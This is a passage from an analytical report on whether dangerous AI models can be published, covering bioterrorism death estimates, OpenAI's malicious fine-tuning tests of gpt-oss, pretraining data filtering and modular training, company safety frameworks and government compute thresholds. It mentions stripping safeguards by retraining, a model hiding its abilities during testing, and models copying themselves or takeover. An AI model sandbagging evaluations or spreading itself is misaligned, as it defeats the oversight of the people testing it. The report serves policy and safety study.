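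Governments could take control of the most dangerous models. This would answer the complaint that nobody elected the companies' chief executives, but it would give the models to institutions that already have armies and police. The June order is not encouraging, because the government's letter to Anthropic gave no details of the concern behind it, and the company shut down both models. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants them to do it through a transparent process set out in law.

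Gomes would divide control among countries through a body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. People could still download open models, but chips would include mechanisms to verify how they were being used. Gomes admits that older chips and civil liberties are serious difficulties. Howard had already objected that such monitoring would have to reach people's personal computers to be effective. Inspectors could avoid that by monitoring only large data centres. They would then see most of the computing power needed to dominate a country, but not a single machine used to ask about a virus.

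## Can publishing a dangerous model still do more good than harm?

Ryan Greenblatt expects published models that can help amateurs make biological weapons to cause about 100,000 deaths a year. He still thinks that publishing them would probably do more good than harm, even compared with offering them only as a service. If he is right, a high expected death toll is not enough to make a model too dangerous to publish.

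### A hundred thousand deaths a year

Greenblatt made his estimate in 2025, in response to Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical education make weapons of mass destruction, and was mainly worried about biological weapons. In *When is it important that open weight models aren't released*, Greenblatt compared a world where somebody publishes models with this ability to one where all such models stay closed and have good safeguards.

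Most of the extra deaths in Greenblatt's estimate come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thinks published models would raise the chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. A rise of exactly 0.1 per cent would mean an average of 30,000 deaths a year. Reaching his total of 100,000 would take a rise of about 0.33 per cent, or a smaller chance of something much worse. For example, a 0.1 per cent chance of 30 million deaths and a 0.02 per cent chance of 350 million would together give 100,000. Greenblatt expects rare, extreme events to matter a great deal, partly because one famous attack might inspire others. His total is therefore possible, but much of it depends on assumptions he does not state.

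Even if he is right, a yearly chance of 0.33 per cent means a 99 per cent chance of getting through three years without a pandemic of this kind. Three years without one would therefore be almost no evidence that the estimate was too high.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, made a similar estimate, starting from the number of people with relevant training and the small share of them who would ever try to start an epidemic. He supposed that AI enabled an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan. The yearly chance of an epidemic started by one person or a very small group would rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent, adding 12,000 deaths a year. Righetti expects more epidemics than Greenblatt does, but much milder ones, with a central estimate of 2.5 million deaths each.

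Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed Righetti's work and gave somewhat lower estimates. All of these figures are very uncertain. Righetti's 90 per cent range for total deaths with AI help is 1,200 to 305,000 a year, and Greenblatt's figure falls well within that range.

### What would make up for the deaths

Greenblatt does not think the everyday benefits of publication could justify 100,000 deaths a year. If each death costs between $1 million and $10 million, the damage is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To make up for that, publishing the model would have to make the economy 0.1 to 1 per cent bigger than it would be if people could only use the model as a service, and he doubts it would.

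He changes his mind because of a bigger danger that comes later. He puts the chance that AI systems take over from humanity at roughly 30 per cent, and he thinks published models reduce that chance by helping safety researchers and alerting the public. A small reduction would be enough. If the extra deaths continue for three years, they total 300,000, or 0.00375 per cent of 8 billion people. Lowering the chance of everyone dying by about 0.004 percentage points would save as many lives on average.

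| Estimate | Extra deaths a year | Cut in the chance of everyone dying that offsets three years of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 100,000 | 0.0038 percentage points |
| Righetti, if AI also helps people find new viruses | 48,000 | 0.0018 percentage points |
| Righetti, without that help | 12,000 | 0.0005 percentage points |
| Righetti's reviewers | 6,000 | 0.0002 percentage points |

Publication could raise the risk by 0.004 percentage points as easily as lower it by that amount, since either change would be only one part in 8,000 of a 30 per cent risk. Greenblatt admits that open models may help researchers outside the big companies to make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably bad. If publication raised the chance of everyone dying by that much instead of lowering it, the expected deaths would double.

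So the dispute is much less about bioterrorism than it first appears. Righetti's estimate of the death toll is one-eighth of Greenblatt's, but using it would not settle whether publication makes a later catastrophe more or less likely. Greenblatt says he does not fully justify his answer, which depends on "tricky quantitative questions", and his critics have not measured the effect either.

People who think AI is unlikely to kill everyone should find Greenblatt's conclusion harder to accept. If the risk is only 0.1 per cent, publication would have to remove nearly 4 per cent of that risk to offset the deaths. He says that accepting those deaths probably wouldn't make sense if he expected people to handle future risks reasonably well.

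### What published weights do for safety research

Researchers outside a company who have a model's weights can retrain it however they like, study a version that never refuses, and examine the calculations that produce its answers. If they can only use the model through a service, they usually see just the answers. Tse and colleagues point out that some research on how models work internally is impossible without the weights. Outsiders can also use the weights to check a developer's claims, and testers can attack the model with the same tools a criminal would have.

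A developer could offer researchers much of this access without publishing the model. Greenblatt concedes that better access for safety researchers would make the benefits of open weights "substantially lower". This may be the best objection to publishing, because it accepts everything he says about the value of the research. But the developer would choose who studies its model and could withdraw access from anyone whose findings embarrassed it.

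A commenter on Greenblatt's post doubted that safety researchers needed the biggest models. The commenter said researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's two large models and mostly worked with models of 8 billion or 32 billion weights. By this argument, developers could publish small models and keep the large ones private until the small ones became dangerous too. Greenblatt replied that researchers would use larger models as the tools improved, but he saw a substantial chance of further open models "basically not mattering".

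Research on safer training supports the commenter. In the experiments on removing dangerous knowledge described later in this section, the researchers trained their own models, the largest with 6.9 billion weights. They needed to change what the model learned from the start, so they could not have used the weights of a finished dangerous model. Large models matter more for other questions, such as whether a very capable model would deceive its testers.

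Raising public awareness of a model's dangers is a weaker reason to publish it, because a frightening demonstration can evidently get governments' attention while the weights stay private. The Five Eyes intelligence agencies warned about hacking abilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview, although nobody could download that model.

### The other objections

Some commenters thought Greenblatt had exaggerated the danger. One recalled a contest in which Bruce Schneier asked people to invent cheap and devastating terrorist plots. They came up with plenty, but terrorists hardly ever try anything like them. Greenblatt agreed that very few people want to kill on that scale, but said that a handful of slightly competent attempts would justify probabilities as low as his. Another commenter thought 0.1 per cent was too low.

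A more troubling objection came from a commenter who suggested that COVID-19 had made societies "dumber and more reactive", and worried that a wave of bioterrorism could do the same just when governments needed to make good decisions about AI. Greenblatt weighs the pandemic deaths against a lower risk of AI takeover later. If the pandemics themselves made a takeover even slightly more likely, the world could suffer those deaths without lowering that risk.

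A model might also hide its abilities during testing, so that its developer publishes it by mistake and copies then spread without human help. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks from open weights because they see no substantial evidence that publication makes it worse. That is a reasonable description of past releases, but it is less helpful for judging a model that could spread by itself, since nobody is known to have published one.

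Greenblatt refuses to campaign for release. He also says that a company publishing such a model would be acting unilaterally and aggressively unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly, had made the decision.

He thinks publishing probably becomes harmful once a model can speed up progress in AI methods by a factor of about 1.5, or can copy itself to new computers and keep itself running without help. Either ability would directly increase the risk of losing control of AI, which publishing was supposed to reduce. He is less sure about models that greatly speed up research into new biological weapons, but thinks they are probably too dangerous to publish as well.

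### What 2026 has changed

The main new evidence about amateurs is reassuring. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a trial in which the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to carry out laboratory tasks related to making viruses. Half had only the internet, and the others also had AI models from the summer of 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. About 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group (roughly five people) completed all three main tasks, against 5.2 per cent of the group with AI (roughly four).

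Forecasters had expected the AI models to help a lot. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of the AI group would succeed. After learning the result, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

The trial also casts doubt on written tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises an earlier survey in which experts put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3 per cent. They said it would rise to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists at answering questions about failed experiments. Most did not expect this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had matched such a team by April 2025. Novices using models from a few months later still got no measurable help in the laboratory. Either the experts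 read too much into the test, or novices are held back mainly by something other than a lack of answers.

The trial had only nine successes in total, though, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit, and the models it tested are now well over a year old. Forecasters said they would put the outbreak risk at 0.7 per cent if a repeat of the trial found that 25 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5 per cent of the others.

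More worryingly, Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. The best downloadable models now score higher overall than the closed models available that month, although it is unclear whether they have caught up in biology. A published model might help a government with scientists and laboratories more than it would help the novices in Active Site's trial.

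The best closed models may also have reached Greenblatt's line. METR thinks AI plausibly more than doubles what Anthropic's researchers can do. AI methods might still improve less than 1.5 times as fast, because the researchers also need computing power for their experiments. But the two figures are uncomfortably close. In 2025 Greenblatt guessed that large companies and governments probably wouldn't want to publish models this capable, so campaigners didn't need to worry much about preventing it. That guess looks less reliable now that open models follow the best closed ones within months.

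### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Whatever level of danger is acceptable, a developer can't tell whether a model is below it by testing only the well-behaved version it plans to release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes worst-case tests of whether attackers could raise gpt-oss to the "High" danger level, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

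Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They trained versions of gpt-oss that did not refuse dangerous requests and were as capable as possible in biology or hacking. The biology version beat o3, OpenAI's closed model, by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and lost on the others. On tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than an open model from DeepSeek. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

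Extra training hardly improved the hacking version of the model. Without hints, neither this version nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches, and training on hacking did not fix these problems.

This was a much better test than asking the released model dangerous questions and counting its refusals. The comparison with other open models was also harsh on gpt-oss, because OpenAI did not give those models the same malicious training. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited training data and fairly simple tools, and that they did not try training the model on the hazardous documents OpenAI had removed from its original training data. A determined attacker could find a better method a year later, when OpenAI could no longer respond.

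No one outside OpenAI had a say in the decision, either. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that the company judged its model by its own framework and against a standard that kept changing. People soon made hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. OpenAI had at least explained its reasoning and asked outside groups for advice.

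David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, says that today's tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". OpenAI's tests are still useful, because a model that fails at harmful tasks even after experts have trained it for them is a better candidate for publication than one nobody has tried to misuse. But the result goes out of date. A year after gpt-oss failed at every simulated network attack, GLM-5.3 completed some attacks in a different set.

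### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model trained to refuse dangerous questions may still contain the information needed to answer them, and tests of GLM-5.3 showed how easily people can get past refusals. Filtering the training data is meant to keep that information out of the model from the start.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion weights with and without documents related to biological threats. To find these documents, they searched for text containing at least two words from a list of suspicious terms. In one version, a small AI model then checked some of the documents found, so that harmless ones could stay. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. The models trained on filtered data knew much less about the dangerous topics, and the researchers saw no loss of ability elsewhere.

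O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 rounds of further training on about 300 million tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads. Safeguards added after the original training usually fail within a few hundred rounds. But when the researchers included the dangerous information in a filtered model's prompt, as a search tool might, the model could use it.

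Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that the computing for ten thousand rounds would cost less than $100. The attacker would also need suitable documents and some skill. The researchers' own experiments used models that learn patterns in proteins, which biologists use to predict how mutations will affect a protein. They removed viral proteins from some models' training data. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only about 36 per cent as much as unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but nearly as much on other proteins. Restoring the lost ability cost at most about $80, even for the largest model.

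That model had only 3 billion weights. The cost of restoring the knowledge rose roughly in proportion to size between the two largest models. If this continued, which nobody has tested, restoring it in a model with a trillion weights would cost about $27,000. That would deter someone acting on a whim, but not a government or a well-funded terrorist group.

Better filters for training data may help. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and fragments instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model was only as good at medical text as an ordinary model with one seven-thousandth of the training, and it did little better than guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Filtering whole documents was much less effective, leaving a model as good at medical text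 as an ordinary one with about one-thirtieth of the training. The model trained without the medical words and fragments was also easier to teach to refuse medical questions than an ordinary model, although critics of filtering had feared the opposite.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, pushed medical knowledge out of a model while training it on filtered data. In a model with 1 billion weights, relearning that knowledge took more than 20 times as much text as it did after filtering alone. If the cost rose by the same factor, an attacker who could have restored filtered knowledge for $100 would pay about $2,000.

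When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it filtered out hazardous documents and roughly halved the other biological material in some of the training data. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in this way, and found no clear difference in biology. This is weak evidence against thorough filtering, because halving the material on a subject is very different from removing it.

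The difficulty of restoring filtered knowledge matters less than it seems, because only one team has to do the work. Tse and colleagues note that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the altered version for everyone else to download. Filtering therefore protects people best if nobody with the necessary skill wants to share the result. Greenblatt guesses that removing virology data, or making a model forget it, would cut the risk by a factor of two or three. By his numbers, that would still leave 33,000 to 50,000 deaths a year. He thinks much better checks on synthetic DNA orders could prevent most of the deaths at this level of ability, so the checks would be considerably more valuable than filtering.

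### Keeping the knowledge in a removable part

Filtering also takes the knowledge away from people who need it, such as vaccine researchers. A developer that wanted one model with virology knowledge and another without it would have to train each separately. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., July 2026) proposes a way to get both from a single training run. The research company AE Studio did the work in collaboration with Anthropic.

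One method adds small groups of extra units, called modules, to each layer of the model, with one module for each sensitive subject. Ordinary text trains the main part of the model. Text about virology always trains the virology module, but trains the main part only some of the time, so much of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. The developer can later remove most of that knowledge by switching the module off or deleting it.

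The researchers tested this on a model of 800 million weights, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. Switching each module on or off gives 16 versions of the model. Deleting a module worked about as well as training a separate model without that subject. Training five separate models for comparison took five times as much computing. In further tests with models of up to 5 billion weights, removing a module made a bigger difference in larger models.

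The method did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the training data. Filtering misses unlabelled virology papers, so the whole model learns from them, whereas a virology module that has started to specialise seems to absorb much of what they contain. Even so, the models with their modules switched off predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through training, compared with 85 per cent for the filtered models. Some of that ability is general skill with language, but the models were still far from completely ignorant of those subjects.

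The attackers in these tests were also weak. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge with about half a million tokens, around one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of it. They measured how well the models predicted text, not whether anyone could use them to do something dangerous. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used the method in any of its products and may never do so. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei mentions the method as a possible way to make open models safer, but leaves testing to establish whether such methods work.

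### Publishing part of a model

If modules worked well, a developer could publish the main part of a model and restrict the virology module to approved laboratories, rather than having to publish or withhold the whole model. The intermediate zone would then apply to particular capabilities instead of whole models.

In the earlier example, with a 10 per cent chance of escape, a model that could do 50 units of harm was worth 5 if withheld and −36 if published. Suppose 48 of those 50 units were biological harm. Publishing a version with no biological danger, and keeping the complete one private, would be worth 7.2, provided the published version was just as useful to the public. But if a third of the biological danger remained, which is Greenblatt's more hopeful guess for filtering, the value would fall to −7.2. The developer would have to remove about 95 per cent of the biological danger before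 publishing the reduced version was better than publishing nothing.

Filtering and modular training also lead to different answers about whether to build a dangerous model. If filtering keeps a model from learning virology, thieves can't steal that knowledge from it. Modular training leaves the dangerous version on the developer's computers. In the example, the risk of its escape counts as 4.8 units of harm, so the virology module is worth building only if its controlled use does more than 4.8 units of good. Publishing the main part could make theft more tempting, because a thief would need only the module to complete the model. Each module in the 800-million-weight experiment was about a sixteenth of the model's size, and a smaller file is easier to smuggle out.

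Some capabilities will be much harder to leave out of a model than virology. A model can be useful to nearly everyone without knowing how to work with dangerous viruses, but hacking overlaps with ordinary programming. Greenblatt considers the ability to speed up AI research the most clearly too dangerous to publish, and it is also one of the hardest to leave out. It requires programming, mathematics and the ability to plan experiments, which are among the main reasons people want a powerful model.

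## Where do AI companies' own rules draw the line?

A developer that can't keep a dangerous ability out of a model can at least decide in advance how much danger would stop it from releasing the model, and how much would stop it from developing the model further. Several companies have published such rules. Meta's first version was the plainest, with one level for models it would release, one for models it would keep to itself, and one for models it would stop developing.

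### Meta's three levels

In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta (2025) started from catastrophes it wanted to prevent, such as the spread of known biological or chemical weapons to people with little skill, or a break-in to a well-defended company's network that is automated from start to finish. For each catastrophe, Meta described threat scenarios, which are the essential steps toward it, and asked how much a model would help someone carry them out.

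| Level | Definition in 2025 | Who could have access in 2025 | Rule in 2025 | Rule in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No significant help with any threat scenario | Depends on the release plan | Release | Deploy |
| High | Significant help, but not enough to make a scenario possible | A core research team | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Critical | Makes at least one scenario possible that would not happen without the model, and safeguards cannot fix this | A small number of experts | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |

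In 2025, Meta's policy had an intermediate risk level, High, for models that the company could build and study but not give to outsiders unless safeguards first reduced the risk to moderate. This was stricter than the way Anthropic later handled Claude Mythos Preview, which about 200 outside organisations could use.

Few models would have reached the Critical level. A model had to "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which by Meta's definition meant that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. Once another company had published an equivalent, attackers would no longer need Meta's model, so it could not count as Critical. Meta also considered only catastrophes that nobody could already cause with existing tools. Defining danger this way builds in the "slippery slope" of judging each release against the last.

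Stopping was not necessarily final either. Meta would pause while it looked for safeguards and checked whether another obstacle still stood between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it found one, it would add that obstacle to its framework as a new threat scenario and rate the model again, possibly as High. This is sensible if the first scenario was badly chosen, but Meta would be changing its criteria while it had an expensive, half-finished model that failed them.

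Meta's framework also gave little guidance on whether to start building a model. Meta planned to compare a proposed model with existing ones before training, test an early version, and repeat the tests towards the end. "Stop development" therefore meant not making a dangerous model any more capable, and the small group of experts would still have its weights.

### The 2026 revision

On 7 April 2026, Meta replaced these rules with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. According to the framework's change log, the rule for High risk changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", the rule for Critical risk changed from "Stop" to "Develop with mitigations", and Meta may now proceed at every level if its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

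Meta's old rules also let it release a High model once it had reduced the risk to moderate, so the new labels make the change look bigger than it was. Some definitions did become stricter. A model is now High if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, meaning only that the model is a material factor. Meta also added loss of control to its list of dangers. To judge whether a catastrophe is new, it now considers what people could do with existing tools but without general-purpose AI, so a rival's reckless release no longer makes a danger count as old. However, one of the two routes to Critical still requires the model to be uniquely enabling.

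Meta's safeguard tests still leave an intermediate zone, where a model can be safe enough to offer as a service but too dangerous to publish. For a model it offers as a service, Meta considers attackers who can only send requests. For published weights, it also considers attackers who can retrain the model. Enough retraining will undo any model's safeguards, so a High model could pass the first test and fail the second, and Meta would then have to keep the weights private.

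Much depends on how demanding the tests are. In an example for biology, Meta says it would want a model to refuse or respond safely to at least 80 per cent of a set of questions related to biological weapons, and to 40 per cent when testers use tricks to get round the refusals. The second figure is surprisingly low for an example of acceptable safety, because a model could meet it and still give unsafe answers to 60 per cent of the questions asked with tricks, even though Meta says it may demand more of riskier models.

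Meta's announcement a day later, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), describes the new framework as "more rigorous". It also introduces Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which applied the framework to the company's latest model and found the remaining risks acceptable. Outsiders have good reason to be wary when a company changes its rules and judges a new product by them in the same week, although this does not mean the old rules would have blocked Muse Spark.

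### Guarding a model while building it

Under its 2026 framework, Meta might have to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe and that the company could not make safe to deploy. Meta would have to restrict the weights to very few people, which it calls "functionally incompatible with continued active development" because a larger team needs to work with the model.

Suppose that each person with access has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of leaking the weights in a given year. The chance of a leak that year is then about 1 per cent with 10 people and about 39 per cent with 500. In the earlier example, where the model brought 10 units of benefit, going from 10 people to 500 would lower the upper limit of the intermediate zone from 1,000 units of harm to about 25. So the zone can have an upper limit simply because the number of people needed to build a model makes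 it harder to guard.

Better tools could move that upper end. If staff can run experiments on locked-down servers without being able to copy the weights, 500 people can work on a model that only a handful could steal. Meta's statement is true of how companies usually develop models, but it may not stay true. The statement also implies that a finished model is easier to secure than one still in development, because fewer people need to touch it.

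Restricting access helps much less if the danger comes from the model itself. Meta thinks that biological and hacking catastrophes are more likely to come from people misusing a released model, but that loss of control may be about equally likely with any kind of deployment, including internal use. Meta therefore also classes a model as Critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario. Meta thus accepts that a model can be dangerous even in its builder's hands, though it would still go ahead with such a model if its safeguards were good enough.

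### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model's capability as High if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and as Critical if it could open up unprecedented new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a Critical model needs them during development as well. OpenAI can therefore build a High model before its safeguards against misuse are ready, as long as it doesn't release the model until they are.

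*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review posted online, objected that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to a Critical capability. OpenAI later announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing. Less than four weeks after that, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra but limit the most powerful hacking capabilities to a smaller group of testers, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026).

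Astra may never have been a Critical model, since failing to rule out a capability does not show that the model has it. But OpenAI's plan shows how a company can open most of a model's abilities to the public while keeping its hacking ability under restricted access.

Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reviews the case for a model's safety before external launch if the model reaches what the company calls a critical capability level. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the company extended the review to large-scale internal use. It also linked each capability to one of RAND's security levels, and recommended the strongest protection, around level 4, for a model that could automate AI research. That priority is sensible because a thief with enough computing power could use such a model to build stronger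 ones. The recommended protection is also stronger than what the leading companies were thought to have in mid-2026.

Anthropic's policy has changed the most. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company promised in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set conditions under which the company could "deploy or store" a model. By including storage, the policy treated having the weights as a risk even if nobody used them.

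Anthropic issued a substantially new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026, and by 8 July it had reached version 3.4. Its main parts are now recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and regular risk reports with provision for outside review, while the notes on danger levels are in an appendix. Risk reports can deal with evidence that a fixed threshold would miss, but they are also easier to argue about. In May, METR found that part of one report did not adequately support its conclusion. This was an example of the new system working, because an outsider checked the reasoning, but a promise to pause at a set danger level would have been simpler to check.

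### Anthropic's delay and pause

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic wanted the time to secure the weights better and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it follows people's intentions and values. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. No particular incident prompted the delay, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. By contrast, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July security incident had forced his company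 to stop training that summer.

Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, for a separate reason. It had found that its misuse classifiers, the software that spots dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, Amodei wrote in an essay quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The company had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

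Anthropic had postponed building one model, restricted the internal use of another, and kept finished models from the public. Its reasons for withholding models and for postponing one make sense. Weak classifiers are a reason not to release a model but matter little while nobody outside the company can use it, whereas weak security is a reason not to train the model at all, because thieves can steal the weights as soon as they exist.

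How much the training delay achieves depends on its purpose. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low, but even four or five days would give the rest of the world little time to prepare.

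The delay could still be worthwhile if it is used to improve security. For a model that could do 50 units of harm, six weeks of security work that cut the chance of escape from 10 to 8 per cent would prevent 1 unit of harm on average, a tenth of the model's benefit in the earlier example. Nobody has published an estimate of how much safer the weights will be in January. Amodei said Anthropic could extend the delay if its progress by then was unsatisfactory. That is the right condition, although Anthropic will decide what counts as satisfactory.

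Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving later models. Lifland expects this to matter more than the training delay. He estimates that keeping it up throughout a period of rapid self-improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five.

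In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little does not help and the driver needs to stop. Supposing for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, he calculates that the waits would add up to 84 days, which is very little for a process he thinks could end in disaster.

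### Who judges, and who can change the rules

Fortune (2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, on an earlier slowdown at Anthropic. He called it a good first step, but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". His objection also applies to the November decisions. Outsiders could not have used a published threshold to predict that Anthropic would delay training in November, or that the delay would last six weeks rather than six months.

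Written thresholds are often too vague to be predictable either. In 2025 Meta admitted that testing could not yet definitively measure how much a model helps an attacker, so senior staff would make the final judgement. In the 2026 version of its rules, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign a model's danger level, and one of them decides whether to deploy it. Both work for the company that wants to sell the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly argues that OpenAI's framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it leaves so much to the company's judgement of what is enough.

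Companies can also drop a danger from their rules. The first version of OpenAI's framework covered extremely persuasive models, but the 2025 version did not. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this "entirely unpersuasive", noting that the old Critical level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest.

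OpenAI has also said that it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system. This is arguably reasonable if people can already get the same capability elsewhere. But if every company has such a clause, one careless developer's release could lead the others to relax their safeguards, and each could truthfully say that the danger already existed.

The companies reply that rules must change as they learn more about the technology. Anthropic has called for governance of AI risks to be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". Meta notes in its framework that testing is a young science, and it now promises to record and justify every revision. OpenAI (2026) says its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. These are fair points about any single change, but they are less convincing as an explanation of the changes Meta and Anthropic made in 2026. Their models were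 becoming more dangerous at the time, yet the firmest words in both policies, "stop" and "pause", no longer had the role they once did.

Amodei defends the whole strategy more than the wording. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay from September, describes a "middle way" between building AI recklessly fast and not building it, which would give up its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a careful company at the front can pull the others towards better practices, because they compete with it for staff and customers. Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. He still opposes stopping, but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

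Mowshowitz (2026) accepts in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that competition can spread good practices, but considers even the best company's standards "woefully inadequate". If he is right, rivals who copy Anthropic will adopt inadequate standards while the whole field moves faster. Anthropic now lets outside evaluators work inside the company, which makes it harder for the company to hide that it has broken a rule but does not stop it from changing the rule. Amodei himself wants the government to be able to block the training and release of models that pose an unacceptable risk.

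## Should governments control training, release or both?

To use the powers Amodei wants them to have, governments would need two very different kinds of law. To block training, officials have to find large clusters of chips and judge a model before it is built. They can test a finished model before deciding whether to block its publication, but they have to act before the developer posts a file that anyone can copy.

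### What officials can see

Training a leading model is hard to hide. Both European law and a recent American bill use a threshold of 10^25 operations. If each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second in practice, training that takes 10^25 operations would keep 10,000 chips busy for about 29 days. Training that takes 10^26 would need 100,000 chips for the same time. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026), describes chips as "finite, scarce, and physically traceable", while software costs almost nothing to copy. It concludes that governments can realistically control only computing power.

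The size of a computing cluster doesn't show what its owner is doing with it. From outside, a data centre used to train a dangerous model looks much like one used to answer customers' questions. To tell them apart, inspectors would need access to the company's records or machines.

Officials can easily notice a forbidden release, because the publisher has to tell people where to download the model, but by then they can only punish the publisher. They can still stop a forbidden training run if they discover it in, for example, its second week. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risk of losing control of AI, made a related point to the US government in *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024). It mentioned research on models that run only on particular chips, which would make a leaked copy useless elsewhere. It thought that without a safeguard like this, there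 was probably no way to regain control of published weights.

A threshold based on computing power also goes out of date. MIRI estimated that the computing power needed to train an equally capable model halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in March 2024 would take only 10^25 by the middle of 2026. MIRI therefore wanted regulators to be able to lower thresholds quickly, and to set them ahead of time using forecasts of the technology. Even then, a sudden discovery could let a company train a dangerous model with computing power well below the limit.

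### Judging a model before it exists

Regulators use computing power to judge how dangerous a model might be because nothing much better is available before training. MIRI quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman, who called predicting a model's capabilities a "fun guessing game". A limit on computing power will therefore stop harmless models along with dangerous ones.

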